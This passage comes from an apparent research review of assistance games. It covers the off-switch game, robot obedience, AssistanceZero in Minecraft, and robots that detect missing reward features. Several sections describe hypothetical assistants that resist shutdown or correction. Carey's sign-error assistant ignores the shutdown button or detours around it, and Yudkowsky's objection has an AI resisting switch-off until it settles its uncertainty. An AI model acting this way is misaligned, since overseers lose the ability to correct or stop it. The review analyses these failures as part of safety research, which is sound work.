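Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Additional uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an AI agent might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences. A robot with a misspecified reward family can be wrongly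 certain that it will learn them.

### When to disobey an order

An off switch gives the human only two options, but she can often tell the robot what to do instead. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this as a supervision POMDP. At every step the human orders an action, and the robot sees the order and then chooses its own action. The reward is linear in known features, and the human's orders may be mistaken. The paper mostly analyses a repeated game in which actions don't affect later situations, so the robot has no reason to experiment.

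They compare a robot that always obeys with one that estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes the best action for that estimate. The second robot's autonomy advantage is the extra reward it can expect compared with obeying:

E[R(s, robot's action) − R(s, human's order)].

The main theorem shows that the best robot acts on the posterior mean of θ, as in the office-supplies game, and that its autonomy advantage is never negative. Obeying is always an available action, so the best action can't have a lower expected reward than obeying. If the human is perfectly rational, this robot always obeys. Otherwise it learns to correct her mistakes, and eventually follows an order only when the order is optimal.

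This is a reasonable argument against blind obedience, which limits the robot to deciding only as well as the human does. But the theorem assumes that the robot has the correct posterior. A robot with the wrong reward family still expects to do at least as well as it would by obeying, but it may be mistaken.

Milli and colleagues tested this in simulations with ten actions, giving the robot either too few features or too many. Irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it would have been with the correct ones, but it still eventually reached the maximum autonomy advantage because it could learn to give those features no weight. Missing features made it less obedient than it should have been, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that simply obeyed. They conclude that designers should include too many features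 rather than too few when unsure.

A robot whose reward family is missing features may disobey the first order it receives. Suppose the woman with the office supplies can choose between a machine that makes fifty of each item and one that makes forty-five of each with less scrap. She dislikes scrap, so she orders the smaller run. The robot's reward family leaves out scrap, so the larger run is worth 50 and the smaller one 45 for every value of θ. The robot will therefore override her order every time.

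In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that a robot whose reward model is missing features can be "confidently wrong". He suggested that a robot should weigh orders against its own estimate of the reward only if its designers have identified the relevant features well, as they perhaps have for a self-driving car. Otherwise it should defer for a long initial period. He added that a robot able to learn about missing features needs a larger set of possible rewards, so people have to give it more information before it becomes useful.

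### Obey first, then check the model

Milli and colleagues propose policy mixing, which lets the robot decide between blind obedience and acting on an estimate of θ. The robot uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the observed orders most probable. A robot using this estimate should nearly always agree with the human after a single order if it has the right features, because almost any order is the best choice under some θ.

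The robot uses this property as a test. It obeys for a fixed number of rounds. For each order, it finds the θ that best explains that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action under that θ. If it would have disagreed too often, it probably lacks a feature, so it obeys from then on. Otherwise it starts to act on an estimate of θ based on all the orders. In the simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were.

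The test detects orders that fit no θ, but it misses orders that fit a wrong θ well. For example, the mixed orders of the woman who minds waste all fit θ = ½, so the robot passes the test. Suppose that after ten of these orders she asks for ten staples from the scrap-free machine, which could make 12 paperclips instead. With β = 0.1, this order lowers the robot's estimate of θ only from 0.5 to about 0.497. The robot still makes the paperclips, because it prefers them at any θ above 0.455. It won't follow the order until she has given it nineteen times.

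*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a failure that the test can't detect. Suppose the human repeatedly orders a good action, but a programming error makes the robot treat that action and a bad one as the same. The robot predicts every order correctly and passes the test, then performs the bad action whenever it tries to do what she wants. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore the instruction to shut down. The test misses the error because it compares orders with predictions, and the robot represents both using the same faulty description of the world.

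### A sign error

In Carey's main example, the mistake is in the reward form. The human's θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. But with probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error and the assistant believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. The assistant doesn't know that its reward form might be wrong. It infers θ from the human's orders, assuming she nearly always gives the best one.

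An assistant with the correct form can learn from her orders which action to take. One with the sign error assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54, so it ranks that action above the safe one whatever she says. The error and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of cases, where the loss of 50 contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Even if she received the maximum of 2 in all the other cases, the total would be 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6, so she has no strategy that makes the assistant worth using.

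Carey then adds a shutdown button that the human can use after the assistant has started the risky action but before the harm occurs. The button doesn't help, because the faulty assistant treats a shutdown instruction only as evidence about θ, and no value of θ makes shutting down better than continuing.

The button becomes useful if the programmers hard-code the assistant to shut down when told to. The human can then order the safe action and, if the assistant disobeys, order it to shut down. She receives 1 when the reward form is correct and 0 when it isn't, for an expected value of 0.9.

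But this works only if the assistant can't avoid the situation where the button is available. In another version of the game, the faulty assistant takes a detour around that situation, because people sometimes give wrong orders and a mistaken shutdown would reduce its expected reward.

Carey also considers rewarding the assistant for accepting shutdown. A large enough reward makes the faulty assistant shut down, but it makes the correct one shut down too. A more careful method, utility indifference, gives the assistant as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. Carey tests a simple version that calculates this reward once the assistant has reached the button. The result depends on whether the detour is slightly harmful or slightly beneficial.

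| Version of the game | Faulty assistant when told to shut down, or expecting to be | Value the human can secure |
|---|---|---|
| Button, assistant decides whether to comply | Continues | Negative |
| Hard-coded shutdown | Shuts down | At least 0.9 |
| Hard-coded shutdown, detour available | Takes the detour | Negative |
| The same, with a large payment for shutdown | Shuts down, but so does the correct assistant | 0 |
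| The same, with an indifference payment and a slightly costly detour | Shuts down | At least 0.9 |
| The same, with an indifference payment and a slightly profitable detour | Takes the detour | Negative |

A detour might well benefit the assistant, which could find another use for the button's parts or computing power. Setting the compensating reward so that the assistant is always indifferent doesn't solve the problem either, because its preferences then don't determine what it will do. If it let the human break every tie, it would have to defer to her whenever it could shut down, leaving it little autonomy.

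The negative totals depend on the numbers Carey chose. In the game without a button, if the sign error has probability q, the human can expect at most 1.5 − 25.5q, which is positive when q is below about 6%. The example shows that uncertainty about θ gives no protection against an error in the rule that interprets θ, but it doesn't show how often assistance games would go wrong in practice.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a blog post, accepts that misspecification is a real problem. It correctly replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, but also acknowledges that some methods are more fragile than others. An off switch is supposed to work after other safeguards have failed, so it should depend on as few of them as possible. Carey thinks a small module with rigorously checked code should be able to override the assistant, and that the assistant should have no incentive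 to remove the module even if the assistant's prior or reward form is wrong. He thinks such a system can feasibly be described within the CIRL framework, but none of the versions in the table reliably meets these requirements.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, makes a broader objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. An assistant that defers because it is uncertain has a reason to resolve that uncertainty, and once it does, it has no reason to defer.

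*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts to make blue paperclips, and its programmers rush to switch it off, so it rules out blue. A guess between the other two has a 50% chance of being right, so the AI would do better to let the programmers switch it off if it expects them to achieve more than half of the best possible result by themselves. With a thousand equally likely possibilities instead of two, they would need to achieve only more than a thousandth, so greater uncertainty makes the AI more willing to defer.

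But the AI can also resist being switched off, find out which of the two options on its list people want, and then produce it. This is better than either guessing or deferring. If people actually want something that isn't on the list, they may end up with a universe full of red paperclips.

The same option changes the calculation in the off-switch game. Suppose the plan is again worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. Waiting for her decision is worth 5. A robot that could disable the switch, find out the plan's value for itself and then decide would expect 6, minus any loss from finding out. It would disable the switch if that loss were less than 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which arises because the human's decision is the only source of information about U in their game.

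*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports an exchange in which Stuart Russell, a co-author of the CIRL and off-switch papers, replies to Yudkowsky's objection. Russell argues that the AI in the example could be so sure of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero, and that an assistant with a broad prior would keep gathering evidence and asking permission. Yudkowsky answers that the assistant doesn't need to be certain before it stops doing so. He says it will act once it expects to lose more than it gains by gathering further evidence, and it may resist shutdown earlier because it can foresee reaching that point.

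A designer might try to prevent this by giving the assistant uncertainty that no evidence can resolve. But the human's instructions couldn't resolve that uncertainty either, so it would give the assistant no reason to listen to her.

Russell also points out that continuing to observe is an action, which the assistant could propose to the human like any other. If observing might be harmful, the assistant has a reason to ask first. This is a good reply if the reward family includes the possible harm, but otherwise the assistant may wrongly conclude that observing is harmless and see no need to ask.

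His third reply is that a small error may not matter. Suppose the prior excludes the true reward function but includes another that would give people 99.9% of the utility they would get if the AI maximised the true one. They would probably still do far better than they could by themselves. This follows because Russell defines the error by how much utility people lose, but designers can't confirm that the loss is this small by checking that the two functions agree in familiar situations. As the result on omitted attributes shows, a reward function that works well at first can become disastrous when an AI pursues it far enough. The reply also doesn't show that the assistant would accept correction, only that people might not need to correct it.

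Hadfield-Menell partly accepts the objection. He told Filan that an assistant doesn't need an off switch once correct inference has resolved its uncertainty, but that the assistant may always have more to learn if people's preferences drift. He also said it is probably a mistake to build systems whose behaviour approaches that of a fully rational agent, and he expects future systems to devote as much effort to managing goals as to achieving them.

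According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Russell and Yudkowsky seem to disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. It can if the reward family is misspecified, because updating by Bayes' rule can make the assistant ever more confident in the best of several wrong answers. They still disagree about whether designers can write a prior broad enough to avoid this. Russell treats excluding the truth as an avoidable mistake, while Yudkowsky expects any rule people currently know how to state to converge on something far from human values. The universal reward family is broad enough, but the assistant learns too little when using it, so Russell's argument depends on finding a family that is broad and still useful.

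### Steering between known goals

An assistant can resist correction even when its set of goals is complete. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows this with a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks. They have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The intended shape needs either both new blocks at the side or one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the human wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. The robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone. Someone who wanted the first shape would then have to place her block at the side, while someone who wanted the second could place it in either position and would choose the side half the time. When the robot sees a block at the side, its belief in the first shape rises to

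0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = ⅓.

The robot still thinks the second shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top. If the human puts her own block on top, the first shape is already impossible. Whatever she does, they build the wrong shape. This happens whenever the robot initially gives the first shape a probability below ⅓, even if it assumes she is perfectly rational.

The paper solves this by having the robot model a human who thinks about how a simpler robot would interpret her action. If this human wants the second shape, she will put her block on top, because that rules out the first shape, whereas a block at the side would leave the simpler robot unsure. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean that she wants the first shape. In the limit of perfect rationality, it becomes certain of her goal after one action and puts its own block at the side too.

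The main theorem covers what the paper calls action-separable games. In these games, this reasoning gives each goal a set of actions that no other goal shares, and the human can use them to signal her goal without giving up any reward. The theorem shows that one round of the reasoning then produces an optimal pair of policies, with which the human and robot earn as much as they would if the robot had known the goal from the start. Finding these policies also takes little compute, because the running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and each player's number of actions.

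The condition is demanding because each goal needs at least one action of its own, so the human must have at least as many actions as there are goals. The theorem also describes a limit. When the robot initially assigns her goal a low probability, and she expects it to choose its responses very precisely, she must choose her own action far more precisely than that for the signal to be clear.

"Corrigible" also has a narrower meaning here than in the debate about off switches. It means that the human can steer the robot to any goal in Θ, whatever the robot believed at the start. The game has no shutdown instruction. The proof assumes that the true goal is in Θ, so the guarantee requires a correct goal set.

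Suppose she wants a straight tower, with both remaining blocks on top, but the robot knows only the original two shapes. When she places her block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the second shape and puts its own block at the side. According to the paper, a robot that saw an action unlikely under every goal it knows would typically lose confidence and do nothing, though the analysis leaves out such actions. Her action doesn't have this effect because the robot expects it from someone who wants the second shape.

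## How far have assistance games with a known reward form been scaled?

Games with few possible goals, like the block-stacking game, which has two, are common in this field. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistance games that researchers had solved before theirs had around ten or fewer possible values of θ and were set in small two-dimensional worlds where the human might want to collect lemons or gemstones. Malik and colleagues' exact solver handled six recipes. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a game that by their count has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

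### A house that only one player can see

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG) is a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of cubic blocks. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step a player can do nothing, move, place a block or break one. The reward parameters θ are a second grid, the goal, which gives the right block type for every cell. Only the human can see this grid.

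The reward depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of placing and breaking actions that would turn the current state into the goal. Each step earns the amount by which this distance falls:

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

where s′ is the next state. Laidlaw and colleagues print the two distances in the opposite order, which would penalise every correct block. Their text says that a correct action earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, so the order above must be the intended one.

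Without discounting, the rewards over a whole game add up to the total fall in edit distance, so a mistake that someone undoes doesn't change the total. Training used a discount factor of 0.95, so placing a block where there should be air and removing it ten steps later reduces the total reward by 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. The assistant can therefore risk guessing. The formula has no separate penalty for the human's effort, which falls only because the assistant places blocks that she would otherwise have had to place.

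The houses come from *CraftAssist* (2019), a project on conversational Minecraft assistants in which participants could build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled down many of the houses to fit. A goal must leave a gap of one block on every side, so it occupies at most 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 cells, and ten types per cell allow 10⁵⁷⁶ different grids. Their paper gives the figure as "over 10⁴⁰⁰" without deriving it; 400 free cells would allow 10⁴⁰⁰ grids.

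Both numbers include every arrangement of blocks that fits in the space, and almost none of these arrangements looks like a house. The goal for each game came from a collection of real house designs, split into separate sets for training and testing. The assistant had not seen the test houses during training, but it had seen many walls, floors and roofs.

### Predicting θ one cell at a time

Once the designer fixes a human model, the assistant faces a POMDP, a single-agent planning problem in which part of the state is hidden. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, AssistanceZero, adapts AlphaZero to this problem. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which tries out sequences of moves in simulation. A chess program can compute the position after any sequence of moves and determine who has won, but the assistant can't compute the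 next state or the reward, because the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on the hidden θ.

AssistanceZero fills these gaps with predictions. Its network reads the history h of states and actions so far and has four outputs, called heads:

- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
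- The reward-parameter head gives the probability of each block type in each cell of the goal.
- The human-action head gives the probability of each action the human might take next.

At each simulated step, the search picks an assistant action, favouring those that have done well so far, those the policy head recommends and those it has rarely tried. It then draws a human action from the human-action head, computes the resulting state and estimates the reward as an average over goals:

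R̂(h, aᴴ, aᴿ) = Σ_θ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) p̂(θ | h′),

where h′ is the history with the new step added. When the search reaches a history it has not visited before, it uses the value head to estimate the rest of the game and passes the result back to the earlier steps. During training it ran 100 of these simulations before every move.

This reward form avoids the need to add up 10⁴⁰⁰ terms, which no computer could do. Placing a block changes the edit distance only in that block's cell, so the expected reward depends only on the probabilities for that cell. The reward-parameter head outputs ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells, or 11,000 in all. If the block she wanted in one cell could depend on what stood in any other, the same calculation would need a probability for every combination of types in every pair of cells, or about 60 million numbers.

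The form also splits the reward into parts earned by the human's action and the assistant's. The search can score the human's simulated action with beliefs updated on that action, since a person who places a block probably knows that it belongs there. It can score the assistant's action with the beliefs from before that update, because an assistant that can't see θ reveals nothing about θ by acting. This gives the same average as the formula above with less random variation.

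The assistant never sees θ while it plays, but the training program has access to it because the program chose the house. Supervised learning can therefore train the reward-parameter head to predict the house from the history, using the true house as the label. The human-action head learns in the same way from the simulated human's next action. The policy head learns to copy the search's choices, and the value head learns from the rewards that followed.

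Laidlaw and colleagues found that the reward-parameter head tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so they penalised it for departing from its earlier predictions. When they removed this penalty, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18%, though both figures have wide margins of error. When they removed the network's memory of earlier steps, the share fell to about zero.

### Why a standard method failed

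They had first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the target house, but it contributed nothing as an assistant that couldn't see the target.

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to noise in the rewards. The shared reward includes whatever the human earns or loses, which the assistant controls only indirectly. Even a sensible guess can lose points, since a block with a 70% chance of being right still earns −1 three times in ten. Games can also last 1,500 steps. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards was that placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, so PPO learned to do very little.

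Several changes helped slightly. The best version had no memory, received reward only for its own actions and got extra training in choosing the right block type. It built 7.2% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding only the assistant's actions abandons the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

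Training PPO to predict the house as a side task didn't help, and adding it to the best version lowered the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8%. So prediction alone doesn't explain AssistanceZero's success, and using the predictions to plan seems to matter. Planning helped mostly during training, when the search produced better moves for the policy head to learn from. In testing, the policy head alone did as well as the full search.

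### Modelling people from 18 games

The simulated human also needs a model, so Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games, half of them alone and half with an experienced Minecraft player as the assistant. They asked the five to build quickly and efficiently.

They compared eight human models of three kinds. Two used reinforcement learning to build as well as possible, one of them with added randomness to approximate the noisily rational model. Three imitated the recorded actions. The other three used piKL, which runs a tree search for high reward but starts from an imitation model, so its choices stay close to what people do. The table compares the main ones. A lower prediction error means the model gave higher probability to what people did when playing alone.

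| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (roughly noisily rational) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, all 18 games | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, all 18 games | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reinforcement-learning models build far faster than people and predict their actions badly. The imitation model predicts individual actions well, but its small errors accumulate over a game and it falls behind. The piKL model comes close on both speed and prediction. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others, the piKL models produced the best assistants and the two reinforcement-learning models the worst. This result is a concern for the theory of assistance games, which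 relies heavily on the assumption that humans are noisily rational.

The piKL human model plans as though the assistant will do nothing, so it never chooses an action to teach the assistant unless the recorded players tended to do so. AssistanceZero finds a good response to this human model. It does not address the harder problem in the original CIRL paper, where both players adapt to each other.

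### What the assistant achieved

The first three rows below use an imitation-based human and the rest use the piKL human. Human actions count only placing and breaking blocks.

| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
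| piKL | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| piKL | Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| piKL | Pretrained and fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| piKL | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the imitation-based human needed 21% fewer actions and the piKL human 27% fewer, and both finished more of the house. The piKL human's average over 1,000 games fell from 245 actions (±4) to 179 (±11). Laidlaw and colleagues don't define these margins, but the drop is several times larger than either.

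The pretrained assistant resembles a program that autocompletes code. It learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the human's next action without seeing the goal, and it acts when it is confident of that prediction. Fine-tuning then trained it to copy the expert who had assisted in the nine recorded games. Because there were so few recorded games, the comparison shows how much more AssistanceZero gained from a little human data and a fast simulator, but it is weaker evidence of how imitation would perform with plenty of examples.

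Laidlaw and colleagues didn't run RLHF, so their results don't show whether AssistanceZero beats it. RLHF would require people to judge the assistant's individual moves, more than half of which are steps from one cell to another. It is hard to say whether stepping left was more helpful than stepping up.

The assistant had also trained with the same piKL model used to test it, so the experiment with real people matters more. Sixteen participants each received a different house from the test set. After a practice round, each built that house four more times in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the fine-tuned imitator and with a human expert. Nobody told them which assistant they had, and none of the assistants could see the goal.

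| Assistant | Helpfulness out of 5 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned imitator | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone (one-sided p < 0.05). The sample of sixteen people is small, but AssistanceZero did much better than the imitator and still fell well short of the expert.

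Some of the assistant's behaviour looks like understanding of the task. In examples on Laidlaw and colleagues' project page, it digs out the inside of a foundation after watching the player outline it, and continues a roof that the player has started. In another game, it built the stone walls one block too high, but after the player broke one of the extra blocks, it helped remove the rest.

### Many goals of one kind

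The figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ is the number of reward functions in the family, not the number of kinds of wish they cover. Under every one of them, there is a single correct grid of blocks, and the players should reduce the number of corrections still needed to match it.

Suppose a player wants help with the walls but wants to build the roof herself. She lays a few roof blocks, and the assistant finishes the job, as it did in the demonstration. Each block it places earns +1 under the true goal grid because the reward doesn't depend on who placed it, so no value of θ can represent her preference for building the roof herself.

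She might break one of its blocks so that she can put it back herself. For anyone in the assumed family, breaking a correct block loses a point, so the assistant has reason to conclude that the block was wrong. It might then clear the rest of the roof, as it cleared the extra layer of wall. She has no easy way to explain herself, since the only signals in this game are movements and blocks. Nobody has tested the assistant with such a player.

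The family also cannot represent some preferences about the finished house. Another player would be happy with stone walls or wooden ones, as long as they match. The assistant can best approximate this by believing the goal is all stone with probability ½ and all wood otherwise. If it then places two wall blocks, the expected number of correct blocks is one whether or not they match, because two stone blocks are either both right or both wrong, and one of each gives exactly one right. The assistant is therefore indifferent between a matching wall and a mixed one, though the player cares only about matching. In practice it would probably continue in stone after she placed a few stone blocks, because walls match in most of the houses it has seen. That habit comes from the prior and doesn't help if she leaves the choice of material to the assistant.

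None of the 10⁴⁰⁰ existing goals includes a player's wish to build the roof herself. Adding a yes-or-no parameter for that wish, with a penalty for interfering if she has it, would include it and only double the number of goals. Doubling the length, width and height of the largest house would give 4,608 cells and 10⁴⁶⁰⁸ possible grids, but still would not include her wish.

Laidlaw and colleagues designed the experiment as a test of planning, and they showed, as intended, that a large assistance game is tractable. But the study couldn't reveal a misspecified reward family, even with real people, because each participant was assigned a house design, which the game displayed as a transparent blueprint. The experimenters had therefore supplied a θ from inside the family. The sessions with participants did test whether the human model worked for people other than the five it came from.

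AssistanceZero could in principle handle rewards that don't split into cells. It could sample a few dozen complete goals from its beliefs and average the reward over them, which would let the reward depend on whether walls match. The designer would still have to include matching in the reward function, and it is an open question whether AssistanceZero would learn as well from such rough averages.

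### Smaller games and public play in later work

Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly used far fewer goals. The two-shape game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* has nearly the same reward as MBAG, +1 for each correct block and −1 for each incorrect one. That paper's method and the algorithms in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* take longer as the number of goals grows, so they are infeasible for 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. AssistanceZero avoids this problem by not handling whole goals one at a time.

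*MindZero* (2026) tests a helper in a grid world where the human wants to put together two blocks of particular colours. The set of goals is again small, but the helper has to propose possible goals itself instead of choosing from a list. It also has to decide when to act on a guess, because waiting too long leaves little to help with and acting on a wrong guess may set the human back.

Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* announces an open-source Minecraft assistant that uses the AssistanceZero setup and retrains on a recording of each game its user completes. Gensyn, which runs a shared computing network, expects the method to apply well beyond games, but the announcement includes no measurements of how much the assistant helps.

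In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) define θ as a user's intention written in ordinary language. They state that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, cannot be applied to such goals. A network can predict and score a house cell by cell, but a request to make a letter sound less formal cannot be divided that way.

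## Can an assistant notice a missing feature and learn it?

In the systems described so far, the designer chooses which features the reward can depend on, and the assistant learns only how the reward depends on them. To learn a missing feature, an assistant would have to notice that none of its possible rewards explains what a person is doing, and then work out what is missing. Roboticists have developed methods for both steps and tested them mainly on a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee.

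### Judging whether any reward fits

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a person who corrects a moving robot arm by pushing it. The arm's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance between the cup it carries and the table. Suppose she pushes the arm away from her body because she doesn't want coffee on her clothes, but the robot has no feature for its distance from people. Her push also accidentally lowers the cup. A robot that treats every push as evidence about its existing features will infer that she wants the cup closer to the table.

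The method assumes that people don't waste effort. If she had only wanted the cup lower, she would have pushed straight down. If her push is an inefficient way to change the known features, she probably wanted to change something else. The robot applies this idea in five steps.

1. It works out how the push u would bend its planned path, and adds up each feature along the old path and the new one.
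2. It finds u*, the gentlest push that would have produced the same feature totals.
3. It estimates β̂ = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)], where ‖u‖² measures the effort of a push and k is the number of joints, here seven.
4. It turns β̂ and the change in features into a probability w that the push was about a known feature. To do this it uses data from an earlier experiment, in which the researchers knew what each person was trying to correct.
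5. It changes its weights by αw[Φ(new path) − Φ(old path)], where Φ is the list of feature totals and α sets the size of the step.

Suppose her push takes an effort of 10. If the gentlest equivalent push would have taken 9, β̂ is 3.5. If it would have taken only 1, β̂ is about 0.39, so w is lower and the robot learns less. At w = 1 the robot learns as much as an ordinary method would, and at w = 0 it ignores the push.

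Bobu and colleagues use β, which usually measures a person's rationality, to estimate how much the robot should rely on its features to explain that person's behavior.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extend the idea to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm from start to finish. The robot processes these afterwards, so it has time to keep a joint belief about θ and β. After each demonstration x, it multiplies its belief in every pair (θ, β) by

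P(x | θ, β) = exp(βR_θ(x)) / Σ exp(βR_θ(x′)),

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The sum should cover every possible path x′, but the robot approximates it with 1,500 samples. It considers 19 combinations of feature weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. All 19 weight vectors have the same length, so that differences in scale can't be mistaken for differences in β.

When β is very low, the model treats all paths as about equally likely. If the demonstration is a good path under some θ, a higher β makes it more probable, so the robot becomes confident in that θ. If it's a poor path under every θ, a higher β only makes it less probable, so the robot's belief settles on the lowest β and no θ is much more likely than the others.

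### Tests with people

Twelve people each guided the arm from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. The robot's three features were efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Belief after one demonstration | Belief after all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Correct and confident in 10 of 12 cases | Correct, less confident |
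| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No θ favoured, low confidence | The same, more clearly |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Sometimes confident that they were avoiding the laptop | Low confidence, leaning towards the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several values of θ favoured | Correct, fairly confident |

The first two rows show the method working as intended. In the third, some paths that protected people's clothes also kept the cup away from the laptop, so a known feature seemed to explain them. The fourth row shows the opposite error. The robot's table feature added up the distance at every moment, so the ideal path was to lower the cup to the tabletop at once and slide it along. Most people lowered it gradually, which looked like poor behaviour even though the robot had the relevant feature.

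Twelve other people made single corrections while the arm followed a fixed path. The estimate β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes aimed at an unknown feature also noticeably changed the known ones, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people hadn't meant to teach it.

In the main user study, twelve participants corrected a robot that carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in half the tasks. The study measured regret as the difference in features between the robot's path and the desired one. The new method gave significantly lower regret than learning fully from every push when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), but the methods did not differ significantly when the robot had the feature (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning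 with the new method (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of whether the robot did the task as they wanted (p = 0.35) and understood what they wanted (p = 0.46) did not differ significantly between methods.

The survey results make sense, because an assistant that ignores a push avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't learn what the person wanted. Both papers report the same study, so the 2020 results aren't an independent replication of the 2018 ones. The researchers showed participants which path to teach, so it's unclear how well the method handles people's own preferences.

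### When the fit misleads

A missing feature is sometimes easy to detect. The woman in the earlier example orders forty-five of each office supply instead of fifty because the smaller run leaves less scrap. Under every θ in the robot's family, the larger run is worth 5 more. The robot would expect her order less than 1% of the time at β = 1 and half the time at β = 0, so a single order multiplies the odds of β = 0 against β = 1 by about 75.

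The outcome then depends on how the robot responds. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with a person could stop and ask, but that one getting occasional corrections might dismiss those it can't explain. If the office robot dismisses her order, it will make fifty of each, just as it would have without the check. Milli and colleagues' policy-mixing robot, by contrast, treats poor fit as a reason to obey.

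A poor fit also doesn't show what is wrong, since the person may have made a mistake. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish an error in the reward family from an error in the human model. A robot that asked for a new feature every time someone behaved oddly could waste a lot of their time.

A good fit can be just as misleading, as when the mixed orders hid a dislike of waste. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often in larger reward families, where some wrong reward will usually explain any single action. Enlarging the family therefore makes a missing feature less likely but harder to notice, and the robot needs to observe more varied behaviour to find it.

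Even if the person's behaviour is varied, a method based on fit can't detect a feature that makes no difference to anything she has done, such as scrap when she works by hand.

### Teaching the missing feature

Once the robot notices a poor fit, it can ask for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the robot ask about only the missing feature. The robot could instead ask for more demonstrations and use a neural network to learn a reward over everything it senses. But a demonstration combines several things a person wants, so the network has to learn both what they are and how the person trades them off.

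The person answers with feature traces. To teach the robot about the laptop, she starts with the arm above it, where the feature is strong, and moves the arm away until she is comfortable with the distance. She doesn't have to put a number on any position. The robot assumes only that the feature never increases along the trace, and it allows for mistakes by giving the comparison "s has more of the feature than s′" the probability

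e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)).

Every pair of states on a trace provides one such comparison. The robot also assumes that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. In the experiments, a trace had 39 states on average. Ten traces of that length contain 7,410 pairs, and comparing starts with starts and ends with ends adds another 90, so a few minutes of moving an arm could yield 7,500 training examples. These examples are far from independent, but they provide much more information about the feature than ten labels would.

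The robot trains a small neural network on these comparisons and adds the resulting feature to its list with a weight of zero. It can then learn the feature's weight from the push it couldn't explain earlier.

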